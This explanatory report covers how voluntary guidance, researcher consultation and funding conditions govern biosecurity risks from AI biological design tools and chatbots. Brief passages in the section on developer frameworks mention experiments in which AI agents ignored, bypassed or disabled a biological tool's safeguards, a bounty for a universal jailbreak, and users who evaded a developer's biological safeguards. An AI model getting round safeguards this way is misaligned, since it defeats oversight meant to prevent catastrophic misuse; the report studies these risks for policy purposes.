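# How non-binding guidance and researcher consultation shape biosecurity rules for AI models

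## The models, the risks and the kinds of rule

Biosecurity means protecting dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the knowledge needed to make them, from theft and deliberate misuse. Biosafety deals with accidents, such as a laboratory leak. Artificial intelligence became a biosecurity concern because AI models that help scientists predict and design biological molecules could also help someone make a weapon. Governments have responded mostly with voluntary guidance and conditions on research funding, and they have often consulted scientists before writing either.

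The problem of dual-use research is older than AI. Scientists do this research for good ends, but others could use the results to cause harm. A study of how a virus escapes antibodies, for instance, helps vaccine makers and might also help an attacker. More people could now do such work. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new actors as AI improves, DNA becomes cheaper to make and laboratories automate.

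### Biological design tools and general-purpose models

A biological design tool is a specialised AI model trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or genomes. The developers of Evo 2, a prominent example, trained it on about nine trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA) from every domain of life, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs yielded working viruses in the laboratory. This work is of medical interest because doctors have used natural phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Other tools design proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. One such tool, AlphaProteo, produced binders 3 to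 300 times stronger than those from earlier design methods.

General-purpose models, such as chatbots, can answer questions on biology and chemistry. Researchers have also built laboratory assistants on top of such models. CRISPR-GPT, one of the review's examples, plans gene-editing experiments, and junior researchers who used it edited genes successfully.

People put requests to a chatbot in words, so its developer can train it to refuse the dangerous ones. A genome model takes in and produces sequences. It has no representation of what the user intends, as Chan and colleagues point out, so refusal training does little for it. Rule-writers therefore have to rely on safeguards outside the model, in decisions about who may use it and what happens to its output.

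The developers differ too. A few large companies build the leading chatbots, whereas one survey counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey team examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone could download and alter them.

US officials use a broader term. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a request for information, a public notice in which an agency asks outsiders questions before deciding what, if anything, to issue. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defined chem-bio AI models as those that can help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Taken literally, the definition covers a chatbot that can analyse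 a protein, but the examples in the notice are all specialised systems, such as protein design tools and platforms that run experiments on their own.

The two kinds of model increasingly work together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how AI agents (general-purpose models that can plan tasks and operate other software) may select and run biological design tools for a user. This could let people with little training use tools that once required expertise, and let experts design something more harmful than they could alone. The Forum is an industry body whose members build such agents, so they know the subject well and have a stake in how governments regulate it.

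### How chemical risks differ from biological ones

A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the harm it can do depends on how much of it someone makes and delivers. An attacker needs materials, equipment and a way to move a quantity of poison. A small amount of a pathogen may be enough because it copies itself, and a contagious one can spread far from where it is released. Toxins fall in between because living things make them but they do not multiply. US policy counts them as biological agents.

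As a result, the controls developed differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and lists of the substances, including ingredients, that states must declare and control. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and governments concerned about biological risks have instead focused on laboratories and, more recently, on companies that make DNA to order.

Most of the rules now under discussion focus on biology, though their names often include chemistry. But one of the best-known demonstrations of AI misuse comes from chemistry. Researchers took a model built for drug discovery, changed it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new. They did not make any of the molecules, and a list of candidates is far from a weapon, but the episode showed that a small change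 can make a useful design model harmful.

### From training data to the laboratory

Between a dataset and a dangerous organism lie several steps, and a government or funder can attach a rule to any of them.

Training data is the first stage at which a rule could apply. A rule could require developers to leave certain data out of a model, or require the holders of a dataset to restrict who sees it. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, though no law required them to. Such choices rest on the idea of an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, a dataset that links changes in a virus to its ability to infect people could be accurate and useful to vaccine researchers but also hazardous.

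Rules can also apply to the model itself, requiring tests for dangerous abilities before release or protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Another possible requirement is managed access, which means giving a tool or dataset only to users who have passed a check, with stricter checks for riskier items. Chan and colleagues consider control of access the most consequential safeguard, because a developer who publishes the weights can no longer monitor use, withdraw the model or filter its output.

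At the design step, a person uses the model to produce a sequence or a molecule. Developers can screen requests and outputs, keep logs and, where an AI agent controls equipment, require a human to approve each critical action. Work that stays at this step is in silico research, which is done entirely on computers. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), or High-Risk Research Policy, does not prohibit such research, even the design of novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a US list of concern takes part. The policy does apply once a researcher proposes to build a dangerous biological agent that came out of this research.

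Someone then has to physically make the design, usually by ordering DNA from a company. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that an AI-generated design remains a prediction until somebody synthesises and tests it. That makes the order a natural place for a check. DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Suppliers look mainly for sequences of concern, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The US health department, HHS (2023), has published "recommended baseline standards" for these suppliers. Under the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening of November 2026 (the 2026 Screening Policy), recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy only from certified suppliers, as NTI explains in *New U.S. DNA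 screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The same requirement covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. For chemicals, the comparable checks apply to sales and exports of controlled ingredients.

The last step is growing, testing and modifying the biological agent in a laboratory. This work is subject to registration, inspection and containment rules, and to the federal ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. US policy defines such research as work that could seriously harm society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways, such as helping it to spread or to resist treatment.

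AI has so far helped novices less in the laboratory than at the computer. Chan and colleagues review a randomised study of 153 participants in which novices with access to language models from mid-2025 were not significantly more successful at laboratory tasks, although they made modest gains on intermediate stages. On biosecurity-related tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The laboratory study tested models that are now more than a year old. Still, as of the 2026 review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then built and confirmed.

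The two American policies of 2026 apply mainly to two steps in this chain, the order and the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service observes that the 2026 Screening Policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools or AI models. In the United States, the choice of training data, the release of a model and its everyday use therefore depend largely on guidance and developers' own decisions.

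### Four grades of rule

Rules on chem-bio AI models differ more in the consequences of not following them than in the actions they recommend or require. Nearly all of them fall into four grades based on those consequences.

| Grade | Definition | Example | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Advice from a government, professional body or company group that carries no legal penalty | The baseline standards for DNA suppliers from HHS | No legal penalty, though customers or colleagues may object |
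| Funding condition | A requirement that binds only those who accept a funder's money | The High-Risk Research Policy | The funder can withdraw the money and bar new federal life sciences funds for up to five years |
| Voluntary code attached to a law | A code that companies may sign as one accepted way to meet a legal duty | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU AI Act | A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the law, and faces the law's fines if it fails |
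| Statute | A law that binds everyone within its scope, whoever pays for their work | The laws behind the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls listed pathogens and toxins | Fines or criminal prosecution |

The kinds of rule can overlap. Institutions that take no federal money fall outside the High-Risk Research Policy, which only "strongly encouraged" them to set up equivalent oversight. But the policy also warns that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funds later, which gives a laboratory that hopes to win a grant a financial reason to follow the guidance. A funding condition can also have some of the force of a statute. NTI notes that the 2026 Screening Policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government, so a false assurance to a funder could lead to court.

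### Who issues the rules

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates research policy across the US government. In April 2024 it issued the 2024 Screening Framework, a set of rules on DNA orders that relied on suppliers' own statements of compliance. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, records that OSTP made buying from compliant suppliers a condition of federal life sciences funding. The 2026 Screening Policy has since replaced the framework.

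NIST writes technical standards and tests but has no general power to punish people who ignore them. It runs a programme on *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and the White House has assigned it to set the standards for the 2026 Screening Policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, evaluates AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and issued the 2024 request for information under that name. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, writes White House policies into the terms its grant-holders must accept.

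No regulator oversees these bodies. As of 16 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from those in the Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Congress had also not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI models. Narrower laws, federal guidance and self-governance apply instead, depending on the experiment and the organism.

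Other governments have divided the work differently. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science department, tests advanced models. It also publishes the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 nations support, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released the second version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on that version, among other documents. A United Nations scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report, also in July 2026.

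Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, examines parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand to screen DNA orders. She expects American purchasing rules to spread screening abroad, more because suppliers want to sell in the US than because of diplomacy. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that suppliers can adopt, the World Health Organization advises governments on dual-use research, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, maintains a common screening protocol for its members.

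### Where the views part

Some scientists and officials want guidance that researchers help write. Others prefer conditions on grants or binding legislation, and still others think it is too early for new rules on models of any grade. Much of their disagreement is about four questions.

- Do people follow guidance that nobody enforces? If most laboratories and companies do, a statute adds cost for little gain. If the careless and the malicious are the ones who ignore it, high average compliance offers little comfort.
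- Does consulting researchers change what the rules contain? Scientists know where a badly drawn definition would catch harmless work, but they also have an interest in lighter oversight, and an agency can collect comments without acting on them.
- Should scientists share risky biological data and findings openly? Openness lets others check results and build defences, and nobody can recall a dataset once people have copied it.
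- What do the rules cost legitimate research? The answer depends on how many harmless projects a rule delays for each dangerous one it stops, and on whether better drafting could bring that number down.

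## The case for voluntary guidance and self-governance by scientists

Scientists who favour voluntary guidance often point to a February 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. It was about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether a common bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus could infect the people who worked with it. The biologists developing the technique raised the alarm themselves, paused some of their experiments and drafted safety rules. Supporters of self-governance conclude from this episode that people who know the science can write rules sooner than a legislature can, revise them as knowledge improves and persuade colleagues abroad to adopt them.

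### Asilomar and the first rules for recombinant DNA

In 1973, the two chairs of a scientific conference wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences to warn that hybrid molecules could have unpredictable effects. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, who formed a committee of leading researchers. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter, described in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that inserted genes from animal viruses into DNA that could infect bacteria. It also urged researchers to think hard before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked the NIH to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

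At that meeting, the participants agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable safeguards. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Low-risk work also required restricted access and a ban on drawing up liquids by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves and negative air pressure, which keeps airborne material from drifting out. High-risk work required a facility with air locks, where staff showered on leaving and the exhaust air passed through filters or an incinerator.

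The participants added biological barriers to these physical ones. Researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. The participants judged some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes, too dangerous for any facility then available.

The participants did not expect all of this to be right. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start, and proposed annual workshops to reassess the risks. They also offered the document as a stopgap for individual scientists to use until national bodies wrote their own codes.

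In the United States, the NIH issued guidelines modeled on the Asilomar recommendations in June 1976, 16 months after the conference. It required grant recipients to comply, so advice that scientists had volunteered became a funding condition less than two years after Berg's letter. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as researchers learned more about the hazards.

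The rules also spread without a treaty. Almost a third of the participants at Asilomar came from outside the United States, and the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of scientists, helped to sponsor the meeting. In February 1976 an EMBO committee proposed the draft NIH guidelines as the framework for Western Europe. EMBO's motives were partly competitive, as it wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that European laboratories would not fall behind. Cassata and de Chadarevian quote one EMBO council member who had heard a suspicion that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", exploring the technique themselves while asking others to wait. EMBO later helped to loosen the rules. Fast revision also had a drawback, because a high-containment facility built in Heidelberg under the early rules soon became obsolete.

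Asilomar has a large gap as a precedent for AI. The meeting excluded biological weapons, according to Rice University's account of a 2025 anniversary summit, which produced a statement on hazardous data. Containment protects laboratory researchers first, so they have a selfish reason to follow the rules, but a scientist who publishes a design model bears little of the risk that a stranger will misuse it. The 1975 rules also covered work in physical laboratories, which institutions can inspect, whereas anyone with a computer can copy an open-source model.

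### The protein designers' commitments

Protein designers have made the most direct attempt to repeat Asilomar for AI. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a safety summit. The guests included computational biologists, ethicists, scientific publishers and staff from the White House science office, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. The discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), also known as Responsible AI x Biodesign. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had joined when UW Medicine announced it, and the list had grown to 186 by April 2025.

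The signatories make ten promises, each with suggestions for carrying it out.

| | The signatory promises to | For example, by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do research that benefits society and avoid work likely to cause harm or enable misuse | Choosing projects that promote health or knowledge |
| 2 | Help prepare for outbreaks and other emergencies | Working on faster vaccines and diagnostics |
| 3 | Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to the industry standard | Keeping a shared list of such suppliers |
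| 4 | Help to improve DNA synthesis screening | Joining secure tests that look for gaps in it |
| 5 | Keep evaluating their own software and reduce any meaningful risk | Limiting the release of a tool whose risks they cannot resolve |
| 6 | Improve the methods of evaluation | Developing shared tests with experts from other fields |
| 7 | Review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Inviting regulators as well as scientists |
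| 8 | Report concerning research practices | Telling the authorities if someone intends to design a harmful protein |
| 9 | Communicate benefits and risks | Disclosing known risks when they publish software |
| 10 | Revise the commitments and teach them to newcomers | Discussing them with students and at conferences |

The third promise is the easiest to check, because a laboratory either buys from a screening supplier or does not. The fifth matters most for the models themselves, and it lets signatories decide which risks are "meaningful". No organisation checks on the signatories, who may carry out each promise as they choose. The statement starts from the position that the benefits of sharing methods strongly outweigh the risks, and that nobody should exaggerate risks as an excuse to limit open science.

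DeepLearning.AI, an education company, welcomed the effort in *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, but called the commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions". It also thought they might "forestall onerous regulations", which a sceptic would count against them. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article by health security researchers who want governments to do more, was more favourable, calling the commitments a "crucial first step".

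The list of signatories is the best evidence that guidance crosses borders. It includes researchers at Peking University and Hubei University of Technology, whom American funding conditions are unlikely to bind. GeekWire reported an important gap among the early signers, who included no researchers from Google DeepMind, which built the AlphaFold protein model. Two people from the company were on the list by April 2025. The promise to revise the commitments has also had some effect. In January 2025, experts at a *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* built on them by recommending actions for scientists, policymakers and funders.

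### Frameworks that AI developers write for themselves

Several companies that build general-purpose models instead publish a framework in which they name a dangerous ability, say how they will test for it and commit in advance to safeguards if a model has it. They commit early because a company with a finished product and a launch date is badly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is an example of self-governance. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it could meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The higher "Critical" threshold covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new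 threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human involvement. Such a model needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI published another governance framework in May 2026, covering chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Congressional Research Service also describes a competition in which the company offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past ChatGPT's biosafety safeguards in general. Paying outsiders to attack the safeguards is a useful check because it does not rely on the company's own assessment of them.

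Chinese developers have frameworks of this kind too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the one from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI. The evaluators ask what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. One attacker they consider is a group with hundreds of researchers, PhD-level biology expertise and good but not leading facilities. A model that gives novices little help might still save such a trained team months of work, and a company that tested only for help to novices could miss that risk.

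Voluntary guidance can adapt quickly to new risks. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) told NIST that hardly anyone had worked out how general-purpose models and specialised biological ones might be dangerous in combination. By July 2026, the Forum had published advice on that problem. Experiments had suggested that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards inside a biological tool. The Forum therefore recommends that developers spread protections across the model, the tool and the systems that connect them, with logging and human review for riskier work. It also advises them to monitor the agent's code and its use of tools, because a single exchange with a user may look harmless. A law drafted in 2024 with chatbots in mind could easily have missed these risks.

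The Forum's advice is still preliminary, though. It contains no threshold or deadline, and a member company can disregard it. NIST's draft guidance on misuse is also voluntary.

To keep safeguards up to date, developers also have to learn from the people who get around them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had evaded its biological safeguards, including blocks on access from certain regions. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. Supporters of self-governance take this as a reason to leave the details of safeguards to developers, who see the attempts first and can adjust. Under this approach, though, the public learns of such failures when a company chooses to report them.

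### Professional codes and an ordinary project

Chemists and biologists had codes of conduct long before the current AI models. Practitioners from 24 countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 with support from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their work to benefit people and the environment, raise awareness of misuse, and accept responsibility for preventing it. Supervisors should also make sure that nobody uses chemicals, equipment or facilities for illegal or harmful ends.

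The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 serve a similar purpose in biology. Researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed them with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The guidelines' ten principles cover subjects such as managing risk throughout a project, training staff and deciding carefully what to publish. Institutions can adapt them into their own codes of conduct. Chinese and American researchers agreed on the text even though their governments have struggled to cooperate on biosecurity.

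Researchers cannot tell from principles this general what to do in their daily work. In *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, Hattab (2026) tries to give more practical guidance to people who use AI with biological sequences. The article adapts a three-phase assessment: identification, risk–benefit analysis, and repeated review leading to a decision. Hattab accepts that researchers still dispute how much AI adds to the danger, but considers assessment worthwhile anyway.

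Suppose a university team wants to improve gene therapy. Many gene therapies use adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease, to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Some patients cannot have these treatments because they already have antibodies against the virus. The team plans to train a model to design new outer viral shells that those antibodies will not recognise. This is an ordinary medical project with an obvious benefit.

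In the identification phase, the team compares its plan with a list of warning signs. *Dual use potential of life sciences research* (2013), the code of Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, has a usable list of 13, including weakening the immune response to a microorganism and changing which hosts or tissues it infects. The gene therapy virus is a poor weapon, but the project needs a closer look because the team is teaching a model how to evade antibodies, and someone might apply the method to a dangerous virus.

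Next, in the risk–benefit analysis, the team weighs the benefit to patients who currently have no treatment against the chance that someone retrains the published model on data from a human pathogen. The team should estimate how much easier its work would make that. It can then reduce the risk without giving up much. It might train only on the harmless virus, publish the successful designs while offering the model's weights through managed access, and order its DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

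The German code specifies a procedure for review and decision. The project leader completes a checklist and shows it to a superior, even if no warning sign applies. If one does, the leader writes the risk–benefit analysis and the superior can stop the project. If the superior lets it continue, the project goes to the head of the institute, who can ask three in-house experts for written opinions before deciding. The assessment is repeated when results are unexpected, and again before publication. For example, if the team's model turned out to predict antibody escape in influenza as well, the team's plan to share the weights would need a new decision.

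In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) call for a risk–benefit review before development begins, with set criteria for which projects need one. They observe that current proposals concentrate on testing and safeguards after training, and they consider an earlier review realistic because most developers of biological models are academics. The protein designers promise to evaluate their tools before release, but by then a team has spent its money and wants to publish. Changing the training data is much easier while the project is still being planned.

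### How guidance gains force without a law

A scientist who ignores a code faces no legal penalty, but others can impose consequences, most simply through contracts. A laboratory that keeps the protein designers' third promise will not buy from suppliers that do not screen, so those suppliers lose business. Companies can also write such conditions into their terms of sale or partnership agreements. Voluntary rules can also serve as trials for binding ones. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's screening protocol began as an arrangement among suppliers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that screening has since become part of other industry standards and the requirements for federally funded research.

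Journals have influence because scientists need to publish. The protein designers suggest that proof of DNA screening could be a condition of publication. To submit a paper, scientists at the Robert Koch Institute must already show its head that a dual-use assessment took place. Journals in general have been slow to adapt. Many of their dual-use policies predate generative AI and focus on listed pathogens, so a paper presenting a new design model may not prompt any questions. Scientists can also post their work online first.

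Funders can go further because they can ask to see the work. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, invites them to sign its voluntary *Bio Funders Compact* (2024). The compact's options include inspecting laboratories, reviewing research plans as they change and auditing written procedures. A private foundation could use these powers to enforce a professional code that no government has adopted.

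Insurance could have a similar effect. An insurer can charge more for risky behaviour or refuse to cover it, and NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* argues that this shapes conduct long before anything goes wrong. A laboratory might follow a code to keep its premium down. But it is hard to work out whose premium should rise, because one company may supply the AI model, a second may make the DNA and a third may run the experiment. The developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose and the laboratory controls the work, but none of them sees everything. An infection can also spread to countries where none of them operates, which makes the possible loss very hard to price.

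The last route is through the courts. In a negligence case, a judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a recognised code is evidence of what careful people do, so a company that ignored its industry's guidance would have to explain why. Compliance is not a complete defence, however. In a well-known American case from 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

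Courts have not yet settled what this means for AI and biology. NTI describes legal claims over other harms, including one alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police about threats made on its platform before a mass shooting in British Columbia. Such cases may clarify what precautions an AI company must take to protect third parties. But they are brought only after the harm has happened, and the damages from a pandemic could exceed what the company could pay.

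### The objection that scientists judge their own work

Critics of self-governance object that the people who write the guidance are also the people it restrains. These people gain from publishing, winning grants and selling products, and they may in good faith underestimate the danger of work they believe in. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that the NIH has run many systems of research oversight and delegated the decisions to self-regulatory bodies, such as university biosafety committees. The paper questions whether such overseers can be objective about research at their own institutions. It also notes that much work on pathogens and biological models happens outside government-supported institutions, where these committees may have no role.

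AI companies' frameworks are open to the same complaint. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision about its models. The 2025 version of its framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so commercial pressure could weaken the requirements when they mattered. Academic developers often have no documented risk assessment to criticise. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found such assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its database.

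Defenders of self-governance reply first that expertise is scarce. To judge whether the gene therapy model would work on influenza, a reviewer must understand both the model and the virus, and most people who understand both work in the field. An independent official without that knowledge would depend on what the scientists said anyway.

They can also point to Asilomar's record. Researchers there agreed to delay experiments that they badly wanted to do, and they began with strict rules. They said in 1975 that the hazards might prove smaller than they feared, and they promised to relax the rules if so. The disasters they had worried about did not occur, so relaxing the rules kept that promise. A critic might still see the change as self-interested, and EMBO's worries about competition give that reading some support.

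The most practical reply is that someone other than a project's author can approve it. The Robert Koch Institute gives that decision to a superior and then to the head of the institute. This should guard against a project leader who is too attached to an idea. It helps less when the whole institution wants the project, because every reviewer works there. NIH has tried to address this since the 1970s by requiring biosafety committees to include members from outside the institution.

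Some developers now accept the need for outside judgement too. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments should require the leading AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a public agency. Companies would still contribute most of the technical knowledge, but they would lose the final say on whether they had done enough. This addresses the complaint about self-judgement better than an internal review can, but it makes the system less voluntary.

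## The case for conditions on research funding

Anthropic's proposal depends on governments passing new laws. A research funder can require outside review sooner, because it sets the terms scientists accept with a grant and can stop funding those who break them. Supporters of funding conditions see them as a way to get enforceable rules without waiting for a legislature.

The NIH rules that grew out of Asilomar still work this way. In a comparison with a proposed replacement, NIH (2026) describes them as a "term and condition of award". The current rules cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The draft would extend them to laboratory work with natural agents that cause human disease, and to toxins and prions. An official at each institution would also have to sign an assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. NIH can make all these changes without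 a vote in Congress.

Conditions on research funding matter because Congress is slow. Hopkins finds that DNA screening has bipartisan support as a national security measure but still faces congressional gridlock, and she recommends, among other things, using the government's purchasing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that conditions on grants speed up the market's adoption of screening. A supplier that sells to universities may find it simpler to screen every order than to run separate systems for grant-holders and other customers.

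### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. Within the United States, agencies were to suspend such research until a new policy was ready. OSTP had 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 Screening Framework and 120 days to do the same for the 2024 policy on dual-use research. It also had 180 days to produce a strategy for governing risky research that is not federally funded, with a proposal for legislation if existing powers fell short.

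NIH acted on the order faster than most legislatures could have. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) appeared two days after the order. According to the University of Minnesota's page for its researchers, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, NIH would suspend existing funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and refuse new applications. On 18 June, NIH gave institutions until the end of the month to review all their projects and report any that met the definition (Elliott, 2025).

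The order also directed agencies to write penalties into every life sciences grant and contract. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years. A scientist's violation may also count as the employer's, so universities have a strong reason to watch every laboratory on campus. Recipients must also certify that they do not take part in or fund non-compliant research abroad, even with money from other sources.

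Another term concerns the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly lie to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf for a share. But the lie must be material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. Under the order, recipients agree in advance that their compliance is material. This should make cases easier to bring, though the Supreme Court held in 2016 that labeling a requirement material does not by itself make it so.

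The government stopped research within weeks but needed over a year to write the rules under which some of it could restart, so the case for speed holds only for the suspension. OSTP's replacement for the dual-use policy came more than ten months after its deadline, and NTI puts the delay for the screening policy at 15 months. Nobody could sue over the delays, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

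In July 2025, between the order and the two policies, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Its biosecurity section also relied on funding. It recommended that all institutions receiving federal research money use DNA suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of trusting voluntary statements. It also proposed that suppliers have a way to share data about suspicious customers, and that CAISI and other agencies evaluate AI models for national security risks. The plan was not binding, but the 2026 Screening Policy made much of the first recommendation a condition of funding.

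### How the High-Risk Research Policy works

The High-Risk Research Policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. The U.S. Government definition has two parts. First, work with a biological agent must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (so far hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules)
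2. disrupting a helpful immune response or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

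Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy agricultural losses or a surge in hospital admissions that disrupts the health system. This requirement narrows the policy considerably, since many harmless experiments change the tissues that a virus can infect. The policy is still broader than the executive order, which covered only research that sought or achieved one of the outcomes and did not mention the susceptibility of animals or plants.

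Cobb (2026), in *Washington Update*, points out that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. No list can name an organism that a model has just designed, so a definition based on outcomes suits AI-designed organisms better. But such a definition is harder to apply, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules worry about vague wording.

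A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences for society. Work qualifies if scientists who know the subject would see a non-trivial chance of this. An outcome they consider possible but highly unlikely does not count. Agencies can fund this research after a review.

Before applying for money, the lead researcher on every life sciences proposal decides whether the work is or may be dangerous gain-of-function research, and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

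If the answer may be yes, the researcher turns to the institution's review body, which has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The researcher and the review body write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include changes to the experiments that prevent a dangerous result, and doing the dangerous experiment very carefully does not meet this requirement.

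The file then goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or 30 days in urgent cases such as a declared public health emergency. The funding agency makes the final decision. Having an independent body answers the main complaint about the Robert Koch Institute's procedure, in which every reviewer works for the same institution as the applicant. The body is less independent of the funders, since they set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Its members are to come from more than a dozen named fields, including microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. The list omits AI and computational biology, though the body may add other fields.

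After approval, the institution must check at least once a year that the project is following its plan. If any federally funded work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. This rule is important for AI-assisted biology because a model's designs may behave in ways that nobody expected at the proposal stage.

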